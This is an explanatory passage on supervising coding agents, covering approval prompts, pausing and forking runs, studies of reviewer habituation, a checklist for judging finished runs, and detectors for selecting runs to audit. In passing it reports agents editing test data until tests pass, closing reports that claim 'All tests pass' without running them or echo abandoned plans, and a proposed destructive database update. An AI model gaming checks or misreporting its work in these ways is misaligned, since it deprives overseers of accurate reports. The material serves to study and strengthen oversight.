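Proof is worth the effort when a property must hold for every possible input and someone can state it exactly, such as a rule that no customer can read another's orders. Its usefulness depends on choosing the right property. Even if someone proved that the repaired pricing function charges `price * (1 - discount)` for every discount from 0 to 1, the shop would still charge 72 dollars. To rule out that error, the proof would have to start from the database row.

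## Approving, stopping and redirecting a run in progress

Checking the delivered code is too late to prevent some mistakes. By the time the shop agent reports that it has finished, it may have overwritten customer records or spent nine hours building on a bad design. To prevent such mistakes, a supervisor has to act during the run, with less information than someone reading the whole trace afterwards.

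### Six controls

| Control | What it does | What the trace must show at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The harness holds an action until the supervisor answers | The exact command, what it will change and where, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Breakpoint | The run stops at a point the supervisor chose in advance, such as the first edit | Why the run stopped, the current files and the next action |
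| Pause | The supervisor stops the run by hand | The current goal, the last few results and any command still running |
| Message | The supervisor adds an instruction while the agent works | Whether the instruction has reached the model, and what the agent did next |
| Edit | The supervisor changes the text of a step | The original beside the new text, with the human change labelled |
| Fork | The agent continues from an earlier step on a new branch | The files at that step, the work the branch keeps, and anything the snapshot can't restore |

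Approval prompts often show only the command. Suppose the shop agent decides to deal with missing discounts by changing the customer database:

```
Run this command?
  psql shop -c "UPDATE customers SET discount = 0.10
    WHERE discount IS NULL OR discount = 0"
```

This command would give 10% off to everyone who should pay full price. It would also erase the difference between a zero and a missing discount, so nobody could tell afterwards which customers had which. The approval prompt doesn't show whether `shop` is a test copy or the live database. If the harness first counted the matching rows, it could add "live database, 4,212 customers, last backup 19 hours ago", which a supervisor can judge in seconds.

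In AgentGUI, a direct message interrupts the agent's current turn, but a change to the task description reaches the agent only after that turn ends. A supervisor who doesn't know this could think the agent is ignoring a correction made in the task description.

AgentStepper has breakpoints that stop a coding agent's run before or after a model query or tool call and let a person edit the text that the harness passes on. Its user study involved finished runs, so it didn't test these controls.

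### What 203 developers say they do

Wu and colleagues recruited developers over five weeks. They started with social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, then used Prolific, a service that supplies paid study participants, to reach people outside North America. Respondents could receive six dollars.

The researchers removed 122 of the 583 submissions for faults such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks. They removed another 251, all from the social media channel, because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, compared with a median of 24 minutes for pilot participants. They removed seven more after manual review. Of the remaining 203 developers, half used agents daily and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States.

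Developers in the survey reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action this way, as did 65 of the other 97 (67%).

The 61% includes anyone who is lax about even one of the seven types. Among all respondents, the share who were lax about a given type ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and outside tools. The comparison between the groups is also imprecise. If the rate for the other developers is 67%, the rate for the careful code reviewers could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, given the confidence interval. Many people who read code carefully clearly don't read every kind of action request carefully, but the two habits could still be related.

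Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They recommend that agents preview the effects of an action in a similar way, but it is not yet known whether previews improve decisions.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. People working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

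In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-generated code, but only 20% logged or audited agent actions. Most therefore had no routine way to notice a bad approval later.

The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, who were not a representative sample of developers. It also didn't ask about standing permissions, which let chosen commands run without a prompt. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible.

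### Selective attention or complacency

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of Claude Code use. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent returns control.

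Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder was more sceptical about the same figures, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but only to about 9% of turns.

Interruptions may also have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting. Since Anthropic plotted the two trends separately, the people who approved everything may not have been the ones who interrupted.

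The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The five reasons Anthropic listed did not include preventing a dangerous action. Similarly, in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Someone watching a run can notice a misunderstanding over several minutes, but a command that deletes a table may finish before anyone has read it.

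Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test of approval prompts. While 1,053 paid testers worked in a practice environment, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not risking their own projects, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if people were three times as careful with their own projects, they would still miss most such commands.

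In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's action prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully people review actions, since most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans than in action prompts, because a plan gives people more to disagree with.

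Both readings therefore seem partly right. People pay selective attention to the direction of a run, and many become complacent about individual actions. Interruptions can correct a misunderstanding but are a poor substitute for a check before an irreversible action.

### Changing the plan or going back

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for agents that browse the web, handle files and run code. The agent first writes a list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept. During the run, the user can pause the agent or take over its browser, then hand control back. The trace should record what the user did in the meantime, or a later reader may credit the agent with the user's work.

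Magentic-UI sorts types of action by whether they are reversible. Uploading a file is always treated as irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling is always reversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask the user. Sorting actions this way would be harder for a coding agent, because a shell command can do almost anything, so the model would have to make most of the important decisions.

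In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) describe AGDebugger, which they built for teams of agents after interviewing five developers, two of whom wanted breakpoints. A user can pause the team, release its messages one at a time, write to one agent or all of them, or edit an earlier message. Editing a message restores the agents' saved state from just before it and starts a new branch, which the user can compare with the original.

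AGDebugger restores only a "good enough" version of an earlier state. For a web-browsing agent, it reopens the page at the same scroll position but can't restore data on the website's server. That may be fine for steering, because the agent looks at the page again before it acts. But the restored state isn't exact enough to prove what caused a failure, as the replay experiments with mismatched random numbers showed.

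Epperson and colleagues gave eight people a failed run of 71 or 90 messages, a list of its known errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. The participants wrote more detailed instructions, simplified requests or changed the plan, and two succeeded. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear whether the edits helped or the agents would have succeeded on a second attempt without them. Participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5 on average.

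In a separate test, six people looked for errors in failed runs. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a version that had no resets or overview. They read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before their first edit, so finding the step to change seems harder than changing it.

VibeTrace puts the fork control on the same picture of the run that helped people answer questions about short fragments. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed found the usual choices too crude, because letting the agent continue could spread an error and restarting it lost good work.

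One study participant asked for a web app that suggests meals. The agent worked out the features with him, then built the whole app in a visual style he disliked. He forked the run from just before development began and told the agent to agree on the design with him first. The agent asked him several questions and built a version closer to what he wanted.

He had to fork the run where the discussion of features ended and the building began, because a fork from the beginning would have lost the discussion and a later one would have kept the unwanted design. He had to find that step in the trace. A message asking for different colours might have worked as well for a small app, but nobody tested this. A fork is more useful when a lot of later work depends on the bad decision.

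VibeTrace can also turn a correction like this into a standing instruction for later tasks. In a test on 20 bug-fixing tasks with simulated user feedback, such instructions cut costs by 15.5%. The pass rate rose from 65% to 68%, less than one extra task per round.

### Adjusting how often the agent asks

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that changes how often it asks for approval. They first surveyed 21 developers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

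Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as never writing to the production settings. It then scores the proposed action from features such as the size of the change, how much code it could affect and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead and appeared only in the final summary, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a flag for later inspection, and those below 0.20 needed immediate approval. Developers can see these thresholds and withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting it for the rest.

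In a small test with 11 file changes, a language model labeled four as changes a cautious developer would want to approve. After training on invented decisions by such a developer, Hedwig requested approval for all four and two others. Claude Code, given the developer's preferences in an instruction file, requested approval for two of the four. For a more permissive developer, the model labeled none as needing approval, but Hedwig still requested it four times. The test had one run per condition and involved no real developers.

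A system that learns from approvals can also learn from careless ones. If someone approves 97% of requests, mostly without reading them, the score will rise and the agent will ask less often. Hedwig records how carefully people review changes, which may help, but later evidence that a change was good or bad would be a better guide. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether anyone can undo a change.

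### An automated audit

A second model can do some of the checking. AgentGUI's "manager" breaks the task into criteria and judges each one using evidence it finds in the trace and files. If something is missing, it gives the agent a report and sends it back to work.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on one synthetic task, in which small Qwen3.5 models had to produce 15 documents from a patient chart of 98 files. They ran each model 50 times, with a 27-billion-parameter model as the manager.

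| Size of the agent's model | Completion before the audit | After one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained most, probably because its main problem was easy to fix. It tended to try saving documents to locations that weren't allowed in its sandbox, the restricted area where it worked. The audit detected the missing files, and the agent saved them again.

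The scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, not whether their contents were right. The manager audited only runs that this program had already marked incomplete, so the test couldn't measure how often an audit would disturb finished work. A simple script that listed missing files might have produced much of the gain. The result supports giving supervisors an automatic check that every requested item exists, but it provides little evidence on whether a model can judge the quality of the work.

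### Where to put checkpoints

A prompt is worth its cost when:

```
p × d × L > c
```

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the supervisor notices, L is the extra loss from discovering the mistake later, and c is the loss from the prompt itself, including any time the agent spends waiting. Reversibility lowers L. If a snapshot can restore a file in a minute, a wrong edit does little harm unless other work builds on it.

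Suppose a run has 119 ordinary actions inside the project and one more, the database update. That ratio comes from Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, of which a model classified 0.8%, or about one in 120, as irreversible. The other figures here are invented. If one edit in ten is wrong and takes an extra five minutes to fix later, errors add an average of 30 seconds per edit. A supervisor who catches 17% of the errors saves about five seconds per approval prompt, less than the ten seconds it takes to answer.

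Now suppose the database update has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take eight hours to repair. The expected loss is 24 minutes, so a careful three-minute look is worthwhile if it catches more than one bad update in eight. For this one risk, the two ways of prompting compare as follows:

| | Every action | Three milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 120, at 10 seconds each | Plan, database update and finished change, at 3 minutes each |
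| Supervisor's time | 20 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Chance of catching a bad update | 5% | 50% |
| Expected repair time remaining | 23 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total | 43 minutes | 21 minutes |

The 5% is the rate from Anthropic's test after 50 or more prompts, and the 50% is a guess about what a clear preview could achieve. With no prompts, the total would be 24 minutes, so prompting on every action is worse than not asking. If people caught only 17% of bad updates at milestones, the total for milestone prompts would rise to 29 minutes, which is also worse than not asking. This comparison leaves out other benefits of reviewing the plan and the finished change, but asking less often is not enough if the prompt is still hard to judge.

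In practice, a supervisor can sort actions like this:

- Let the agent proceed if a snapshot can undo the action and nothing leaves the machine.
- Ask at a milestone if much of the later work will depend on a choice, such as the plan or the layout of a database.
- Ask every time, with a preview, before an action that nobody can undo or that affects other people.
- Block actions that the task never needs, such as reading production passwords.

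Claude Code's automatic mode makes a similar division, letting the agent read files and edit the project without a further check but checking most other actions before they run. However, reading a file can be irreversible even though it changes nothing. Once a password has entered the prompt, restoring the files won't remove it from the provider's servers or the log.

Milestones also depend on recognizing dangerous actions in advance. If the agent puts a database update in a script called `cleanup.py`, a rule based on command names may not catch it. Withholding the live database's password until the supervisor approves the update is safer. In an overnight run, the agent can test the update on a copy of the database and leave the live update until last, so that waiting for approval doesn't hold up its other work.

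## Judging whether a finished run succeeded

When a run ends, the supervisor has the result, the full record and the agent's closing report, and must decide whether the work is right. Verdict accuracy is how often people decide correctly, with accepting bad work and rejecting good work both counted as errors. Most of the viewer studies described earlier measured how fast people found facts, but a supervisor can find facts quickly and still accept a broken program.

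*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people judge whether a finished run succeeded, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. All three studies used Magentic-UI, the system from the previous section, for everyday web errands, so the results apply only indirectly to coding.

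### Errors that people missed

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's standard display, which lists every action, summarizes each group of actions and shows screenshots alongside. Each person ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent while it worked.

| Task | Wrong at the end | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the basket held two |
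| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets at an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find |

These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. They also combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch or repair them, so they don't measure how accurately people judged the runs. The aquarium task shows more clearly what people overlooked. The agent estimated the child's price in six attempts, and only three of those participants noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

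Some participants also changed their standard after seeing the result. One had asked for all the tuna recipes, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". That may be sensible for recipes, but a supervisor who does the same with a list of security fixes is no longer judging the run against the original task.

### Three kinds of summary

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary gave a short written account with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification gave a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always open the full log.

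Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished answers with each kind of summary. Two of the three were wrong.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

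The flowchart was the worst at exposing errors. People who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's process; one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But each summary came with different questions, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. The specification took longest, and some participants found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

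### Faster and more confident

The final design put the checklist and assumptions beside the full log and linked each item to the passages and screenshots it was based on. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

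| | Standard | New | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken, when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects on seconds, scores and ratings. A small correction offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences:

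```
g = (new mean − standard mean) / s  ×  (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))
```

Here s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of verdicts in each. For the time to catch an error, s is 61.7 seconds and each group has 13 verdicts, which gives (229.63 − 270.79) / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (The accuracy figure uses a variant for paired scores.)

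The size of g doesn't measure how certain the effect is. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display might not be faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats several verdicts from the same person as independent.

The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two additional correct verdicts with the new display both came from accepting right answers. The new display may have saved people about 40 seconds on the errors they caught, but they also felt surer of their verdict when they accepted a wrong answer.

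The ticks may have contributed to this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick, which made an unverified claim look like the result of a check.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. The tool reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with its searches and filters still in place, so a person can continue from there. Fourteen people checked eight answers each and corrected them where necessary. Compared with using an ordinary log and links, their average time on the tasks they got right fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. They ended with the right answer in 46 of 56 tasks with the tool and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Both studies are too small to rule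 out a modest gain in accuracy, but neither justifies such a large gain in confidence.

### Why a sensible process is convincing

A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result because failed runs usually have one too. Suppose 90% of successful runs and 80% of failed runs look reasonable. If half of all runs succeed, seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that a run succeeded from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

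In the aquarium task, a right answer and a wrong one could follow the same steps: find the prices, multiply by four visits, and compare the total with the annual passes. The wrong answer differed only in using one price that the agent had made up. A flowchart shows the steps but omits most of the detail that would reveal the error.

Unstated assumptions are even harder to see. The agent never stated its assumption about where the family lived, so the log had no step for it. A search that finds nothing is logged, but it looks like any other search, and a summary built from the evidence for an answer will probably omit it. One participant preferred the specification because it included what the agent "seemed to be unable to find".

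Written reasoning can have a similar effect. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to science and maths problems too hard for them to solve themselves. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's reasoning accepted 76% and 55%, and those who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 68% and 47%. Each group had about 25 people, so the differences on wrong answers may be due to chance. Still, asking for the case against a result as well as the case for it takes little effort.

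### What carries over to code

Unlike these participants, a coding supervisor can execute the result. Developers also often know the project, whereas the web questions covered unfamiliar facts. But a coding run may be far longer, and it may change forty files instead of producing one number. The accuracy figures therefore don't carry over to coding, although coding supervisors probably make the same underlying mistake.

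*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." The interviews don't show how often such shortcuts lead people to misjudge a run.

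The plan is a particularly poor guide to what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, logs and closing reports from real coding sessions. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. A supervisor who compares only the plan and the report may therefore find that they match even though the agent did something else. Departing from the plan didn't predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, however, so it isn't a bad sign in itself.

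A faulty coding run can look convincing, as in one case collected by Yang and colleagues. A user wanted a program to leave certain saved sessions out of a list. The agent added code to look up those sessions and a loop to filter them out, the tests passed, and the agent reported that the filter worked. But the program could reach the filter without the identifiers it needed to decide what to exclude.

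Even professionals who focus only on the code often disagree about whether it is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-written patches. Each patch got five verdicts, which were unanimous for only 118 patches (62%). The developers hadn't maintained the projects, which is also true of many people who supervise agents.

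### What happened over 11,429 reviews

A supervisor also makes this decision many times, and how they make it may change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub. It analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. A review could approve the change, request changes or only comment.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
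|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews instead, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This shift is smaller mainly because averaging over half of a person's reviews dampens the extremes. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest.

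Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. The same projects approved fewer human pull requests over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Agent pull requests didn't get smaller either. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most.

However, a careful reviewer would also approve more and comment less if the code had fewer faults, so the link between approvals and comments doesn't show whether reviewers became habituated or had good reason to trust the code. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which seems to be evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. But each reviewer's experience grew over the same months, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers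 may also have learned from experience which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the code it produced for them.

An eye-tracking experiment gives another reason not to assume carelessness. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners review human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, and scanned it just as thoroughly. But the session lasted an hour, while habituation would develop over months, and the experiment didn't measure how many faults people found.

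### Whether the trust was justified

Records of what happened to agent code after projects accepted it point in different directions:

- Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared agent and human pull requests in the same projects during the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agent changes and 2.3% of the human ones needed a verified fix. Within projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39.
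- *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports how often projects reversed accepted changes within 90 days. The rate for OpenAI's Codex was about half the human rate and the rate for Devin, a more autonomous agent, was about 1.3 times as high. Three other agents were close to the human rate.
- Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses of how long accepted code stayed unmodified. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, the verdict depended on how they did the statistics.

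Approval rose most among Copilot's reviewers, by 9.1 percentage points, so Copilot's favourable results are some evidence that the rise reflects justified trust. But code can also stay unmodified because nobody has looked at it again, and none of these records shows whether individual reviewers became worse at catching faults.

Falling defect rates wouldn't settle the question either. In this invented example, the agent improves while a reviewer either stays careful or gets used to approving:

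| Out of 100 pull requests | Early | Later, still careful | Later, habituated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Faulty and caught | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Approved | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Share of approved changes with a fault | 12.5% | 5.6% | 10.5% |

The code that the habituated reviewer approves gets slightly better, even though the reviewer's catch rate has dropped from two-thirds of faults to one-third. To detect this decline, researchers need to know about the faults in both approved and rejected changes. They could plant known faults of similar difficulty at intervals and track how many each reviewer catches. Or a second person could examine a random sample of early and late changes, running the code without knowing the original verdict.

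Measuring how long people spend reading would also help. Yu and colleagues had data only on the delay between submission and review. The median delay rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting time.

### A procedure for the verdict

The following procedure is meant to counter the mistakes described above. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the most similar method, the specification display, didn't clearly improve accuracy. The main difference is that in this procedure the supervisor writes the checklist and doesn't rely on the agent's account to check off items.

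1. **State the requirements before opening the record.** Take them from the original request. For the shop, a customer with a zero discount must pay full price, a customer with no discount set must still get 10% off, and one with a 5% discount must get 5% off. If the standard changes later, note the change.
2. **Demand evidence for each requirement.** Evidence means a result that the harness or an outside program recorded after the last relevant edit. Mark each requirement as met, contradicted or not shown. In the shop, all three are "not shown", because the fourteen tests never loaded a customer.
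3. **List the agent's assumptions.** Look for values it supplied itself, searches that found nothing and files it never opened. The shop agent assumed that a zero in the database reaches the pricing function as a zero.
4. **Check one claim independently.** Choose the one that would do most harm if it were false and has the weakest evidence. Executing the shop's code for a customer with a zero discount gives $72 for an $80 order, so the supervisor rejects the work.
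5. **Read the agent's summary last.** Compare it with the completed list and look for claims that have no evidence.

Having the agent recheck its own work isn't an independent check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, and the developer then hit an error because a database column was missing.

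A second model can have the same problem if it reads only the trace. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested automatic verifiers on runs in which an action had silently failed to change anything. Two that could read the trace flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones. A third, which compared the agent's actions with the final state, got a perfect score.

One check can show that a run failed, but not that the rest of the work is right. If the claim holds up, the supervisor should move to the next requirement marked "not shown". For a large change, the supervisor may have to accept some of these requirements knowing they are unverified, which is still better than mistaking them for verified work.

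The supervisor reads the agent's summary last because it is short and usually describes success. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the median run had 59 actions and its summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. One contained the sentence "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. A supervisor with a completed list of requirements and evidence would see that no test result supports that sentence. The summary can also include something missing from the list, such as a change to a file not mentioned in the request, which then needs its own requirement and evidence.

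## Choosing which runs a person reads

A team whose agents complete 10,000 runs a month can't check every run that way. Even at ten minutes per run, one person would need nearly ten months. A person or a program therefore has to pick a few hundred, and every method of picking finds some kinds of problems easily and others rarely.

### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a supervisor picks 300 runs at random, checks them all and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all runs is bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

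```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099
```

If a supervisor reads 300 randomly chosen runs out of 10,000 and finds no bad ones, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all the runs are bad. (A quick approximation of this limit is 3 divided by the number of runs read.) There could still be about 100 bad runs, and reading the 300 takes 50 hours at 10 minutes each.

Reading a random sample of runs works well for measuring common problems. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of agents' reports, and a reader would find a problem that common within the first few runs. A small sample is likely to miss rare problems. If ten of the 10,000 runs are bad, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including any of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 2,600 runs, which would take 430 hours.

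The 1% limit also depends on the reader recognizing every bad run. In the last of the Microsoft studies in the previous section, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. If a reader catches the same share of bad runs, finding none in 300 runs shows only that the rate of bad runs is probably below 1.8%.

### What a detector adds, and what it costs

A detector is any automatic filter that flags runs for a person to read. Suppose one catches 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 2% of good ones. With ten bad runs in 10,000, it sorts them like this:

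| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |

A person needs about 35 hours to read the flagged runs, which include nine of the ten bad runs. The random sample took 50 hours to read and would contain 0.3 bad runs on average.

Still, only 4% of the flagged runs are bad, which may seem odd for a detector that is right about 98% of the time. The reason is that good runs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on good runs produces most of the flags. If p is the share of bad runs, c the share of them that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

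```
share of flagged runs that are bad = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)
```

If 10% of runs were bad instead of 0.1%, the same detector's flags would be right 83% of the time. A team that tests a detector on a collection full of failures will therefore find that a smaller share of its flags are right on everyday runs.

When problems are rare, it is better to reduce false alarms before trying to catch more bad runs. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave 29 runs to read, which takes under five hours, and nine of them would still be bad. Catching all ten bad runs instead of nine would find only one more and wouldn't reduce the reading time.

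Fewer false alarms would probably also keep the reader more alert. With 209 flags, the reader dismisses about 22 good runs for every bad one. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and someone reading the hundredth flagged run of the week may also become less careful.

### Rules about risky actions

The simplest detector is a list of actions that a person should always review, such as reading a password file, contacting an unfamiliar server, deleting data or changing a test. A program can check every run for these actions with very little computation, and anyone can see why it flagged a run. A rule against editing test data would have flagged the price-import run, where the agent changed `prices.csv` until the test passed.

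Rules that seem narrow can flag many runs because each run contains many actions. Anthropic's classifier marked 0.8% of agent actions as irreversible. If those actions were spread at random, 55% of runs with 100 actions would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because risky actions tend to cluster in the same runs. A team should therefore count how many runs a rule flags before relying on it.

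A rule at least points to a particular step. If the reader can judge that step in a minute without reading the rest of the run, 1,000 flags take about 17 hours to review.

The length of a model's reasoning is measurable, but it is not a good rule for flagging difficult decisions. In their large collection of runs, Jyu and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes issued complex commands after very little reasoning, and wrote a great deal before trivial ones.

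The shop run would pass every rule mentioned so far. The agent searched the code, changed one ordinary line and ran the tests.

### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how much a run or step differs from those in a reference collection, so nobody has to list dangerous actions in advance. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, an anomaly score for steps.

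One method trains a neural network on successful runs, whose outcomes have been checked against a known answer or the task's own test for success. The network compresses a description of each step and then reconstructs it. The description covers which agent acted, what tool it used, what the text said, and how that text related to the task and to earlier steps. The network also predicts how many tokens the step used. Its errors are larger on steps unlike those in its training data, so a large error marks an unusual step.

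In a failed run, DuoTrace converts each step's error into Z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that run. It then adds something for a sudden rise over the parent, the step that called this one:

```
score = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z of parent)
```

The constant α sets how much a sudden rise counts. DuoTrace keeps the highest-scoring 20% of steps, along with each one's parent and the steps it called directly. For a 300-step run, that means 60 steps and their neighbours.

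A language model then reads this selection and names the step at fault. It named the correct step more often than when it read the whole run, by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six methods. A person could read the same selection, but the experiments involved only models.

DuoTrace can't be used in its present form to choose among 10,000 runs. It compares each step with the average for the same run, so every run has a top 20% of steps, even a flawless one. A team could instead rank whole runs by their errors before this comparison, for example by the largest error in each. The experiments don't show whether this would work, because all the test runs had failed.

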